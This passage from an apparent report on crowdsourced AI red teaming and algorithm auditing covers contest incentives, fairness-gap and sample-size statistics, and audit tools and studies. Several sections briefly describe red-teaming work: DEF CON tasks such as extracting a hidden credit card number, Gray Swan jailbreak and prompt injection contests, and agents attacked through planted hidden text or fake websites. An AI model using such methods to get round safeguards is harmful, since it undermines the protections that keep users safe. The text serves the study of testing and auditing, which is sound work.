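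The payment rules affect what people look for. In a contest run by the GSMA, a trade body for mobile phone companies, contestants rank by the number of challenges they complete, and failed attempts carry no penalty. Two of three judges must approve each success, according to GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*. A contestant who wants to win therefore has reason to look for many quick successes that no judge will dispute, rather than spend a week on one subtle problem. The GSMA can also replace judges and change the judging criteria without notice, so contestants can't be sure that a finding the organisers dislike will count.

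Bias is especially hard to fit into such a contest because it often shows up only when someone compares many outputs. Sweeney's finding, for example, was a difference in rates, so no single ad would have won her a prize.

The DEF CON tasks of 2023 had a similar problem. One of them, "overcorrection", asked contestants to show that a model treated a majority group and a minority group inconsistently, so they had to collect and compare at least two answers. It drew 191 conversations, the fewest of any task, while the task involving a hidden credit card number drew 2,350. Another task, which drew 414, required contestants to show that a model would do something harmful in one language that it refused to do in English. With 50 minutes and a scoreboard, contestants had good reason to choose tasks they could finish in one conversation, though some may have found the credit card task more fun or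 spoken only English.

Better rules can correct some of this. Cattell argued that a flaw report should combine a written account with statistical evidence that the flaw is too easy to trigger, which would let testers earn money for showing a pattern. But no bounty of this kind pays testers for showing that a system works well. The results come from people trying to cause failures, so they don't show how often ordinary users encounter the same faults.

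### Who takes part, and why they leave

Contests at hacker conventions mostly attract people who already go to such conventions. The organisers of the 2023 exercise tried to widen the group, and SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 US states, but these students made up only about a tenth of the contestants.

People outside Western countries are also under-represented. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) describes existing red teaming as mostly focused on the West, although harmful content differs between cultures. Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence held a challenge in November 2024 to help fill that gap. Without such efforts, a contest will tend to miss insults that only speakers of Tamil or Malay would recognise. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) proposes organising public participation around communities' own concerns, which would change who chooses the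 tasks as well as who performs them.

Testing can be unpleasant. The DEF CON tasks included making a model excuse honour killings or child marriage, and making it call some groups of people less valuable than others. Testers who succeed have to read the result. There is little public evidence on how this affects contestants. The organisers' slides list numbers of users, messages and prizes, but include no measure of distress. Content moderators, who read such material all day for social media companies, have reported lasting psychological harm. An hour at a convention is probably much less harmful, but a month of daily attempts might not be. People who belong to a group that a model insults are often the best at spotting the insult, so recruiting them would also mean that they read more of this material.

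Volunteers also leave because the work has become harder. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that participants in the company's first contest, in September 2024, could break some models within minutes and usually broke even the strongest within about a day. The best tester was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Testing an agent now often means building a fake website or planting hidden text for it to find, which takes more technical skill. Fredrikson said fewer people are both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the company's online community, and he thinks the number would be falling if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them.

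Participants are also unlikely to succeed. In a 12-day Gray Swan contest in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke a model even once.

Gray Swan has responded with easier challenges for beginners and certificates that participants can show to employers. It also invites the best performers to work on its testing for clients. These invitations give volunteers a reason to stay but may move some of the most skilled outsiders into private work. In the company's private contests for AI developers, participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so the public may never hear what they find.

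### Why an owner would submit its system

TuringBox depended on contributors, and Epstein and colleagues thought companies might contribute their algorithms to show that they were, for instance, free of bias. This gives a company a reason to submit a system it expects to do well. A company with doubts can test its system privately first and not submit it if the results are bad. If customers noticed which companies were missing and assumed their systems had done badly, more companies would have to take part, but most customers don't know which tests a company has skipped.

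A public test carries other risks for the owner. Journalists may report the worst output and ignore the average, and competitors can study the failures. A successful attack may also spread before the owner can fix the fault. Reputation points on a research website would do little to offset these risks.

Yet eight developers' models were included in the DEF CON exercise. One reason may have been political. The White House supported the event, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) presented it as part of the government's effort to manage AI risks, so refusing could have been awkward. The terms also protected the companies, since nobody could match a failure to a product and the companies saw the report before the public did.

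Owners also benefit from these contests, because thousands of participants can find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a prompt injection contest that Gray Swan held in autumn 2026, a small sum for a large AI developer. So companies do submit commercial systems to outside testers, but the successful hosts have offered them security research and some control over the terms, which TuringBox did not.

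Some hosts can test a model without its owner's agreement. Anyone who can pay for access to a model's API can usually send it test questions, and TuringBox's design allowed contributors to upload a program that sent questions through an API. Gray Swan hides models' names from contestants but now publishes results by name. In the November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded, compared with 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

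That route works for chatbots and other models that companies sell to the public, but not for a program that a bank uses to assess loans or an employer uses to reject applicants, because outsiders usually can't query it. The owners of such systems have little need for hackers' help and a lot to lose from a finding of discrimination, so they are among the least likely to volunteer.

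## How outside testers design tasks

An outsider who can query a system still has to decide what to ask it and what would count as a finding. Suppose two friends, Emily and Lakisha, ask a letting agency's chatbot about the same flat. The chatbot offers Emily a viewing but asks Lakisha for proof of income first, and the friends suspect that it treats people differently by race.

### From a suspicion to a test

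The claim that a rental chatbot is racist is too vague to test. It could mean that the chatbot is ruder to some people, quotes them higher rents or steers them to other districts, and a determined tester could find some reply that seems to fit. A testable hypothesis names the input, the output and the direction of the difference, so that results can show it to be false. For example, a tester might predict that the chatbot offers viewings less often to senders whose names American parents give mostly to black babies, when the enquiries are otherwise identical.

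The friends' own messages can't settle the matter, because they probably differed in wording, time of day and what each woman said about her job. So the tester writes one enquiry and sends it twice, changing only the name. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, call this method "paired demographic probing". The tester uses several names for each group, because any single name also hints at things such as age or social class. The tester also needs many different enquiries, some long and some curt, about different flats, because a result from one message may not hold for others. The tester sends each version in a new session and in random order, so that the first can't affect the reply to the second.

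The tester could instead state the characteristic directly ("I'm a Black woman looking for a flat"). This removes doubt about what a name suggests, but few people write to letting agents like that, so the result might not apply to ordinary enquiries.

Next, the tester chooses what to measure before seeing any replies, in this case the share of enquiries that lead to an offer of a viewing. Someone who collects the replies first and then compares their length, politeness, rents and spelling will probably find a difference somewhere by chance. Posting a dated copy of the plan lets others check that the measure didn't change later.

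Some replies will be hard to classify, such as "You can see the flat once we have your payslips," so the tester needs a rule. For example, a reply might count as an offer only if it gives a time or a booking link without asking for documents first. Two people judge every reply with the sender's name hidden, because judges who know the hypothesis may read an ambiguous reply the way they expect. A third person settles disagreements.

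How often the judges agree shows whether the rule is clear, but the raw figure can flatter them. If about 27.5% of replies contain an offer, two judges who guessed at random in that proportion would still agree 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If judges would agree on 60% of replies by guessing but actually agree on 90%, their score is (0.90 − 0.60) ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than guessing. If the score is low on practice replies, the tester can rewrite the rule before the real test.

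### The fairness gap

The fairness gap is the difference between a system's average outputs for two groups of people. For a yes-or-no measure, the tester scores each reply 1 if it contains an offer and 0 if it doesn't, then calculates:

fairness gap = (total score for group A ÷ replies to group A) − (total score for group B ÷ replies to group B)

If 360 of 1,200 enquiries from group A and 300 of 1,200 from group B lead to an offer, the gap is 30% − 25%, or five percentage points. The formula also works for amounts, such as the rent the chatbot quotes.

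A gap is hard to interpret without the two rates behind it. A fall from 30% to 25% and a fall from 6% to 1% are both gaps of five points, but in the second case one group gets only a sixth as many offers as the other. Some auditors therefore divide the rates instead of subtracting them. In their analysis of Twitter's image cropper, Yee and colleagues define a disparity as a ratio of 1 − ε or less, where ε is the amount of inequality the auditor will tolerate. They found the widest disparity between white women and Black men. The cropper favoured the white woman in 63.5% of pairs and the Black man in 36.5%, a ratio of 0.57. The letting chatbot's ratio would be 0.83. The auditor has to choose a value for ε and defend it, because how large it should be is a moral or legal question.

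A gap of zero between names also wouldn't prove that the chatbot doesn't discriminate. If it turned away everyone who mentioned housing benefit, the rule could exclude far more people from one group, but enquiries that differed only in the name would not reveal it.

### How many queries a test needs

Even a perfectly fair chatbot would produce slightly different rates for two groups, just as two sets of coin tosses rarely give the same number of heads. By convention, testers accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists (the 5% level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does exist (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the true rates, the number of queries needed for each group is roughly:

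n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is 7.84. With rates of 30% and 25%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 queries per group.

The size of the gap between groups has the most effect on how many queries a tester needs, because the sample-size formula squares it. Telling 30% from 20% takes about 290 queries per group, while telling 30% from 27.5% takes more than 5,000. With 100 queries per group, the tester would have about a one in eight chance of detecting a gap between 30% and 25%. Finding no gap in a test that small is very weak evidence that a system is fair.

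The formula assumes that every reply is independent, but here the replies come in pairs. If an enquiry that gets an offer under one name usually gets one under the other too, the tester can analyse the pairs directly and needs fewer of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two replies, about 625 pairs would be enough. Sending the same few enquiries hundreds of times gives much less information than sending the same number of different enquiries.

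Sending 2,500 messages may be cheap, but judging the replies takes time. If two judges each spend 20 seconds on every reply, they need about 28 hours in total. This is one reason testers recruit crowds and some now use AI models to help.

### What happens when testers try twenty ideas

A tester with 2,500 replies will want to check more than one idea, such as whether the chatbot also treats people differently according to their gender, age or spelling. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tester runs 20 independent tests and none of the suspected differences is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

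The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 has to pass at the 0.25% level. This makes real gaps harder to detect, and the tester would now need about 2,400 queries per group to find the five-point gap with the same power. Holm's version loses less power. It ranks the results from strongest to weakest, tests the strongest at 5% ÷ 20, the next at 5% ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first failure.

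Alternatively, the tester can look freely through the first batch of replies, choose the most promising idea and test only that one on fresh queries. This method suits crowdsourced audits well. When thousands of people try their own ideas and post only the surprising results, nobody knows how many tests they ran, so nobody can apply Holm's correction. But a tester can still take a hypothesis from their posts and test it on fresh queries.

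### Where users' hypotheses come from

In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) studied how people come up with ideas for tests. They define everyday auditing as users detecting and investigating a system's harmful behaviour during normal use. They collected 15 cases from news and social media, including Sweeney's search for her own name, and examined four in detail. Typically, someone notices a problem by chance and tells others, who suggest explanations and test them. In some cases the owner then changes the system.

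Users notice things that specialists don't think to test. Shen and colleagues describe a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. The team learned only after launch that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Users often suggest "folk theories", informal ideas about how a system works. A folk theory can be wrong and still be useful if it predicts something. When Twitter's image cropper picked Mitch McConnell over Barack Obama in 2020, someone suggested that the software was selecting for McConnell's red tie over Obama's blue one. A user swapped the ties and posted the image again, and the preview still showed McConnell. Other people varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer said that the cropper didn't use facial recognition, which ruled out another group of theories.

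The tie experiment was a proper paired test because it changed one feature and kept the rest. But it used photos of only two men, and the photos also differed in brightness, expression and much else. The result made the tie theory less likely but didn't establish that race was the cause.

Some hypotheses are much easier to test than others. On Booking.com, angry guests gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and found that the site converted this to 2.5 out of 10. Any guest could repeat the test, and a few tries were enough to show that the scale didn't go down to zero. The site later lowered its minimum to 1.

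From about 2011, business owners suspected that the review site Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Many said their good reviews had disappeared soon after they turned down a sales call. Other users thought Yelp's filter hid reviews by people with few friends or no profile picture, or reviews that were very short. Separating these theories would have required comparing similar reviews of businesses that did and didn't advertise. The forum posts couldn't provide that comparison, because owners who refused to advertise and lost no reviews had little reason to post. The lawsuits that followed failed for lack of scientific evidence. Yelp still got far more bad publicity than Booking.com, so the amount of public attention doesn't reliably show how well users have proved their case.

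Shen and colleagues separate "instance-based" audits, where one output is enough to show a problem, from "comparison-based" ones. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", nobody needed to show that it did so often, or more often than for white people, because it should never have happened at all. The Apple Card case did need comparisons. A technology entrepreneur reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. That was a good reason to investigate, but one couple can't show how the card treats women in general. To find that out, testers need to treat the example as a hypothesis and collect enough comparisons to estimate a rate, including the dull ones that nobody would post. Even the user who ran 92 trials of Twitter's image cropper had a margin of error of about ten percentage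 points.

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits (2023)* notes that some user-driven audits have led large companies to change or withdraw an algorithm. But Shen and colleagues found that in all four cases they examined, users had no good way to keep track of each other's findings. They suggest having some volunteers summarise results so that newcomers don't repeat old tests.

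### IndieLabel and the search for leads

Most users can't label thousands of outputs to find out whether one bad result is part of a pattern. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (*End-User Audits*, 2022) built IndieLabel, a tool that reduces this work to about 20 labels. They tried it on Perspective API, a program that scores comments for toxicity. Publishers such as the New York Times have used Perspective API to moderate readers' comments.

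An IndieLabel user starts by rating about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), the comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable. IndieLabel then takes about 30 seconds to train a small model that predicts how the user would rate thousands of other comments. The model uses collaborative filtering, which film sites use to recommend titles that people with similar tastes enjoyed. It bases its predictions on the user's ratings and the individual ratings from many other people in Perspective's training data.

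Next, the user chooses a topic, such as a group of related insults. A chart shows where Perspective's scores differ from the user's predicted ratings. The user reads some of these comments, decides which ones Perspective got wrong and writes a report for the developers. IndieLabel thus measures the model against the user's opinion, whereas developers often treat a model's labels as correct and look for users who deviate from them.

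Lam and colleagues tested the tool with 17 people who had no technical background. Each audit took about half an hour and could cover several topics. Participants found problems that experts had already reported, along with others that had received little attention. For example, Perspective missed veiled hate that reinforces a stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed.

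These disagreements are only leads, because they rest on predictions from 20 ratings. Some will be mistakes by the small model rather than by Perspective. The predictions are probably worst for people whose views few of the original raters shared, and those are the people most likely to notice something new. Reading the comments before reporting them catches many of these mistakes, but measuring how often Perspective errs on a topic would require people to label a random sample of comments on it.

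A study of seventeen people is enough to show that untrained users can do this work, but it doesn't show how many would do it without a researcher asking them. Lam and a different group of co-authors later released the tool to the public. In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, they explain that reports go to the AI Vulnerability Database, a public collection of flaws in AI systems. Users therefore don't have to rely on a system's owner to record their complaints.

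### When judges disagree

IndieLabel's testers sometimes disagreed about comments that both sides had understood correctly. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it to insult somebody, while others didn't want to see the word in their community at all.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports a survey of 17,280 people who rated comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Adjusting a toxicity classifier to individual users improved its accuracy by 86% on average, so much of such classifiers' apparent error may come from applying one standard to everyone.

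An audit's result for the same output can therefore depend on who the judges are. For example, 80% of the people a phrase targets might find it toxic, but only 20% of everyone else. If the targeted group makes up a tenth of the judges, 26% of the panel will call the phrase toxic and a majority vote will clear it. If the group makes up half of the panel, the vote will be tied.

When two judges disagree about whether a letting agent's reply contains a booking link, a third can settle it, because that question has a right answer. For questions about harm, the auditor can instead publish each group of judges' results separately, report how the votes split and say whose standard the final figure uses. Asking judges for their reasons and showing them some items twice also helps. A judge who gives opposite answers to the same item on two days is probably careless or unsure, while one who keeps giving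 the same unpopular answer for the same reason may have noticed something that the others missed. *Beyond Bias Detection*, a study of community auditors, supports taking such consistent answers seriously, because its participants adjusted their judgements to the situation but applied their ideas of fairness consistently.

The usual measure sometimes leaves out what a community cares about. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four workshops with 22 public school educators in Hawai'i. They give an example in which ChatGPT wrote that Hawaiians welcomed Captain James Cook at first, that tensions grew and that his visit ended tragically with his death in 1779. The answer left out his attempt to kidnap the ruling chief Kalani'ōpu'u, and the venereal disease and tuberculosis his crew brought, which killed thousands of Hawaiians.

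A judge who checked that answer for false statements might pass it. To catch its omissions, a task would need a list of facts that a fair account should include, written by people who know the history. The educators also wanted tools that trace where an answer's information comes from, because the genealogy of knowledge matters in Hawaiian culture. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a tool with a similar aim, which records what users wanted from an AI model and whether they think they got it. Such measures are harder to compare between communities, but a test with comparable results isn't much use to Hawaiian teachers if it misses the errors they worry about.

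### WeAudit and uneven coverage

The company staff whom Deng and colleagues interviewed had trouble making sense of users' reports. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a tool meant to improve both the tests and the reports for systems that generate images from text. It guides users through six steps. They explore by trying prompts, inspect the images and reflect on whether something harmful is going on. They then write a report, discuss it with other users and have others verify it. Users can return to an earlier step whenever a discussion gives them a new idea.

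The tool places the images from two prompts side by side, so a user could compare "a doctor" with "a nurse", or "a family" with "a Nigerian family". A row of male doctors beside a row of female nurses suggests a hypothesis that a single picture of a male doctor would not. A few images on each side are far too few to estimate a fairness gap, but they make it much easier to see what to measure.

In a three-week study, 45 people used WeAudit to examine Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and found failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. WeAudit's verification step can filter out misunderstandings, but like any majority vote, it can also reject valid reports from minorities. It would be safer to have people from the group concerned review rejected reports before they are discarded.

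Ten people who work on generative AI in industry also reviewed the tool and its reports. Park and colleagues write that these reviewers found the reports useful enough to act on and were interested in adding them to their regular testing. Interest expressed in interviews is weaker evidence than a repaired product, but it suggests that better-structured reports can overcome some of the problems that Deng and colleagues found.

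Volunteers' findings can cluster around a few subjects. Park and colleagues report that when young people audited generative AI systems, race and gender were among the biases they identified most often. These are serious problems, but they are also the ones people have heard most about. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors' experiences and identities affect which harms they look for and recognise. Adding more volunteers with similar backgrounds will therefore produce more reports but may not cover more harms.

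A list of reports is a misleading description of a system. If nobody reported a problem with images of disabled people, the system might treat them well, or nobody might have looked. Even if testers try 20 prompts and see no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To track these gaps, organisers can keep a table of groups and topics that counts every test, including those that found nothing. They can then assign the next volunteers to the cells with the fewest tests, or recruit people who know those subjects.

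### AI agents that help auditors

AI models can also suggest tests that a crowd would overlook. Park and colleagues, some of whom work at eBay, built a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC). One AI agent suggests attacks, a second flags possible failures in the conversation, a third drafts the report, and a fourth sorts finished reports for the company's staff. The human auditor chooses what to send, decides what counts as a failure and submits the report.

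In February 2026, 71 students at an American university used HAAC to look for failures in a shopping assistant that the researchers had set up with Google's Gemini 2.5. Most had never done such work. Each student spent 12 minutes with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it, and about half had the help first. The students' average success rate was 4.0% of attempts without help and 14.2% with it. In total, they succeeded in 11 of 248 attempts without help and 51 of 310 with it. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse and 35 had no success either way.

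Some of this improvement may not be real, because the students judged their own success. With help, they saw an agent's assessment of what was wrong before they judged. The agent flagged 275 of the 310 replies, and some students complained that it flagged harmless ones. For 264 of the 275, the student recorded the same type of failure as the agent. Students also rated 43% of replies as high or critical in severity with help, compared with 14% without it. Park and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which version produced them, just as the names were hidden from the letting chatbot's judges.

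With the agents' help, each student used an average of 3.3 attack strategies, compared with 2.5 without it, and covered 3.1 types of product instead of 2.5. Both differences remained statistically significant after Holm's correction. But the average number of failure types rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which narrowly missed significance at the 5% level even before correction. As a group, the students had already tried every strategy without help, so the agents mainly led more students to use the rarer ones.

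However, six students said the suggestions narrowed their thinking. One started writing prompts in the agent's style. This may not matter much in a class of 71, but if thousands of volunteers took their ideas from the same model, their tests could become so similar that having more testers would add little. An auditor could reduce this risk by asking people to write down their own ideas before showing them any suggestions.

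The students relied on the agents most when writing reports, submitting 150 of 160 drafts unchanged. These reports were longer, with a median of 52 words compared with 16, but one student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". A company that recruits users for their opinions of a product could end up with a language model's output instead. Asking auditors for their verdict before showing them the agent's would preserve more of their judgement and reveal how often the two differ.

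It's also unclear whether such agents would help anyone measure a fairness gap, such as a shopping assistant recommending worse products to women. That requires a paired comparison of at least two messages. The version the students used mainly supported single-message attacks, which can be enough to find a bad answer about a herbal supplement.

Park and colleagues then showed the results to four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. The evaluators wanted to know what the students had and hadn't tested, and to rerun successful attacks after a repair. They also wanted to check the agents themselves, including when someone had last updated the attack generator. If its attacks are out of date, the number of failures could fall even though nobody has fixed the product.

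## Gathering evidence through volunteers and test accounts

The students who tried HAAC used it on a shopping assistant that researchers had set up for them. A commercial service is harder to test when its owner won't help, because outsiders have to find their own way to record what it does. They can collect records from ordinary users, organise volunteers to use the service together, or set up test accounts.

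### Browser extensions and donated data

A browser extension is a small program that a volunteer adds to a web browser. It can save what a site displays, such as the ads in a news feed, and when they appeared. Researchers at New York University built one called Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed volunteers. Most extensions work only on computers and miss what people see in phone apps. People who install them also tend to already trust researchers or distrust the platform.

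In data donation, users give researchers a record of what a system showed or told them. Many services let people download an archive of their own data, which can go back years before a study began. However, the company running the service decides what the archive contains. The archive may list every video a person watched but leave out recommended videos the person ignored, and an auditor studying recommendations needs both.

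The records volunteers share can expose other people, such as a friend who commented on a post. Careful auditors collect only the part of the page they need, remove names on the volunteer's computer and let the volunteer check the file before sending it. These protections can also bias the evidence. If volunteers hold back conversations about illness or debt, auditors learn less about the uses where a bad answer could do the most harm.

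### What 26 students reported about ChatGPT

*MonitrLLM* combines an extension with deliberate donation. After a conversation with ChatGPT, a user opens the extension and describes the conversation, its purpose and how it went. The user also rates it from 1 to 5 and pastes in ChatGPT's sharing link, which the researchers' server uses to fetch the full transcript.

The extension collects only what users submit. It identifies them by a random code, and they can delete their reports at any time. Reports can still contain names typed into the chat, so the researchers asked participants not to submit private conversations.

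In a two-week pilot, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports. Twelve reports had share links that stopped working, which left 194 conversations from 25 students. Two of the researchers read every conversation and counted a failure only if the student's rating or comments showed that the goal hadn't been achieved. The researchers put the failure rate at 23.1%, even though average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5.

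Many of these failures would be hard to find from ratings or transcripts alone. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4, and the transcript looked like a productive session, but the student noted that about 10% of the content was inaccurate.

Longer conversations failed more often. The failure rate was 30% when students sent at least one follow-up message and 12% when they sent none. Failed conversations averaged about six student messages, compared with three in successful ones. Some of these students were trying to get ChatGPT to understand the question, which a company might mistake for engagement. These figures don't show that length causes failure, because a bad answer gives people a reason to write again, and hard tasks probably produce both more messages and more failures. Among coding conversations, for example, 80% had follow-ups and 32% failed.

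A pilot this small can show that the method works and that high ratings can hide failures, but it can't show how often ChatGPT fails, even for students, because the participants chose which conversations to report. The researchers suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations, which would help with this problem. Each student sent about eight reports on average, so a few people with difficult coursework could account for much of the gap between short and long conversations. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote the form and the failure categories themselves, although the tool is meant to let communities define success.

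### Shopping for the same groceries at the same time

Reports from separate shoppers, however many, would not prove that a grocery app charges people different prices, because the shoppers might have used different stores or bought on different days. *Same Cart Different Price* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2025) describes how volunteers solved this problem. Groundwork, an economic think tank, worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, a non-profit journalism organisation, to test Instacart, an American grocery delivery service. Instacart bought Eversight, whose software runs pricing experiments, in 2022.

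The organisers held five sessions in September 2025, covering three Safeway stores and two Target stores. In four of the sessions, volunteers joined a video call, selected the same store and added the same 18 to 20 products to their carts. They chose pickup where they could, so that delivery would not affect the prices. Then they took screenshots and left without buying anything. Because the store, products and time were the same for everyone, Instacart's pricing was the most plausible explanation for any difference in price.

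Volunteers could still have seen different prices because they were in different places. The organisers therefore held the fifth session in a conference room in Washington, DC, where everyone shopped from the same spot. The results looked the same as those from the video calls.

About 74% of the products had more than one price. On average, the highest price for these products was 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At one Washington Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average. In Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93.

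Shoppers also fell into groups whose members all saw the same prices on every item. At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven such groups. The carts would probably not have matched so closely if prices had changed during the session or volunteers had misread them.

*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a presentation to a United Nations working group, describes 437 volunteers, all of whom sent in data. The analysis used only 193 submissions because the others were incomplete or wrong. For instance, someone had picked a larger box of Cheerios or a store in the wrong city.

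The volunteers in the Consumer Reports grocery pricing study weren't typical Americans. Many were active members of Consumer Reports, and all could manage a video call, a shopping app and an online form at once. That would make it hard to estimate what the average customer pays, but two shoppers with different prices for the same eggs are enough to show that the practice exists. The sign-up page, Consumer Reports' *Grocery Pricing*, also described what the organisers suspected, which might have influenced volunteers' opinions but couldn't change the prices in their screenshots. Volunteers had to share only those screenshots and a short survey, so nobody needed access to their accounts.

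The estimate of how much this costs families is much weaker. Groundwork Collaborative calculated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, roughly 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a household spends on groceries. But a family would lose that much only if it kept getting the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest.

It's also unclear whether most shoppers paid extra or a few got a discount. In Seattle, 8% of shoppers saw the lowest total, so the other 92% would have paid more. Yet 62% saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins, which may have been the standard price.

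Instacart replied that most customers see the standard price and that ten retailers were running short, randomised tests without using personal data. The volunteers' results are consistent with this. The organisers compared prices by age, race, gender and income and found only small differences that could have been due to chance. But they had data on shopping history only for the Target sessions, and 193 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

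The inquiry also led the companies to disclose facts that screenshots couldn't have shown. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and didn't set the prices there. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge, and had been testing how large that charge should be.

On 22 December 2025, 13 days after the findings came out, Instacart announced that it was ending all tests that gave customers different prices for the same item at the same store. It maintained that the tests had never used personal data, but conceded that they had "missed the mark for some customers". Stores in different places can still charge different prices. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, retailers and food brands can also still test promotions and discounts, so two families could still pay different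 amounts. Instacart had previously said that food brands may use data on shoppers' behaviour.

Regulators can demand information that the volunteers couldn't see. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the data and tools they use to set prices (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The orders are part of a market study and don't accuse any company of breaking the law.

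### Audits with the people affected

The Instacart volunteers collected prices to answer a question the organisers had chosen. In community-led audits, people with a stake in the system help decide what to investigate. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms without their owners' help, often works with groups of such people. It worked with two taxi industry organisations to develop its *Adversarial Audit of ride hailing platforms* (2024), which covers Uber, Cabify and Bolt in Spain. These partners know the trade well, but taxi drivers compete with the three companies, so readers have reason to check which questions the audit left out.

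Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) examines how face analysis treats people with Down syndrome, a group largely missing from earlier audits of such software. The auditors first interviewed four people, including a data engineer and a social psychologist. They then tested Azul, a tool from Zurich Insurance Group that estimates age, gender and body mass index from a person's face, on 20 people with Down syndrome and 20 without.

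Azul's error rate for age was 7.19% for people with Down syndrome and 4.45% for people without it. The errors ranged from −14 to +21 years in the first group and from −9 to +18 in the second. Azul estimated that one 23-year-old woman was five. With only 20 people in each group, one or two bad guesses could account for much of the difference, so the audit is stronger evidence that Azul is unreliable for everyone than that it is less accurate for people with Down syndrome.

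The auditors also ran DeepFace, an open-source tool, on two sets of photos. It identified gender correctly for 72% of the people with Down syndrome and 97% of those without. This gap is much larger, but the second set showed famous people, and professional portraits may be easier to classify.

### Test accounts on TikTok

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used test accounts to examine whether TikTok treats a 16-year-old differently from an adult. Volunteers would struggle to show this, because real teenagers and adults differ in much more than age. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to infer things such as their interests. But under the act, something is an ad only if someone pays the platform to show it. If a cosmetics brand pays an influencer directly, the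 ban doesn't cover the influencer's video.

The researchers created pairs of accounts that gave the same gender and appeared to connect from Germany. One account in each pair gave its age as 16 or 17, and the other as 20 or 21. Both had the same interest, either beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. On the first day, a program searched for videos on that topic, then watched, liked and saved them. In December 2025, the two accounts in each pair used TikTok's main feed at the same time, for an hour a day over ten days. The program used an AI model to check each video's description, then watched and liked the videos that matched the account's interest and skipped the rest.

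Another AI model then used three frames from each video to classify it as an ad bought from TikTok, a promotion the creator had labelled, an unlabelled promotion or something else. Two researchers checked 113 videos by hand. One agreed with the model's choice for 90.3% of them and the other for 88.5%. They dropped the politics pair because its feeds had filled up with AI-generated satire and Pakistani politics, which were hard for both the model and the researchers to classify.

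The six remaining accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were promotional. The table shows how many of these matched each account's interest.

| Account | Matching ads bought from TikTok | Matching promotions by creators and brands |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 |
| Fitness, minor | 0 of 0 | 40 of 45 |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 | 214 of 233 |
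| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 | 82 of 93 |

To allow for topics that are common across TikTok, Solarova and colleagues calculated a "profiling effect":

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic shown to accounts of the same age group with other interests

For the minor interested in beauty, 91.9% of the promotions by creators and brands were about beauty, compared with 5.6% for the other two minors, a difference of 86.3 percentage points. Across the three minors, the difference ranged from 84 to 93 points. For bought ads shown to adults, which the law allows TikTok to personalise, it was 10 to 16 points. Of the 237 promotions by creators and brands that the minors saw, 223 had no label.

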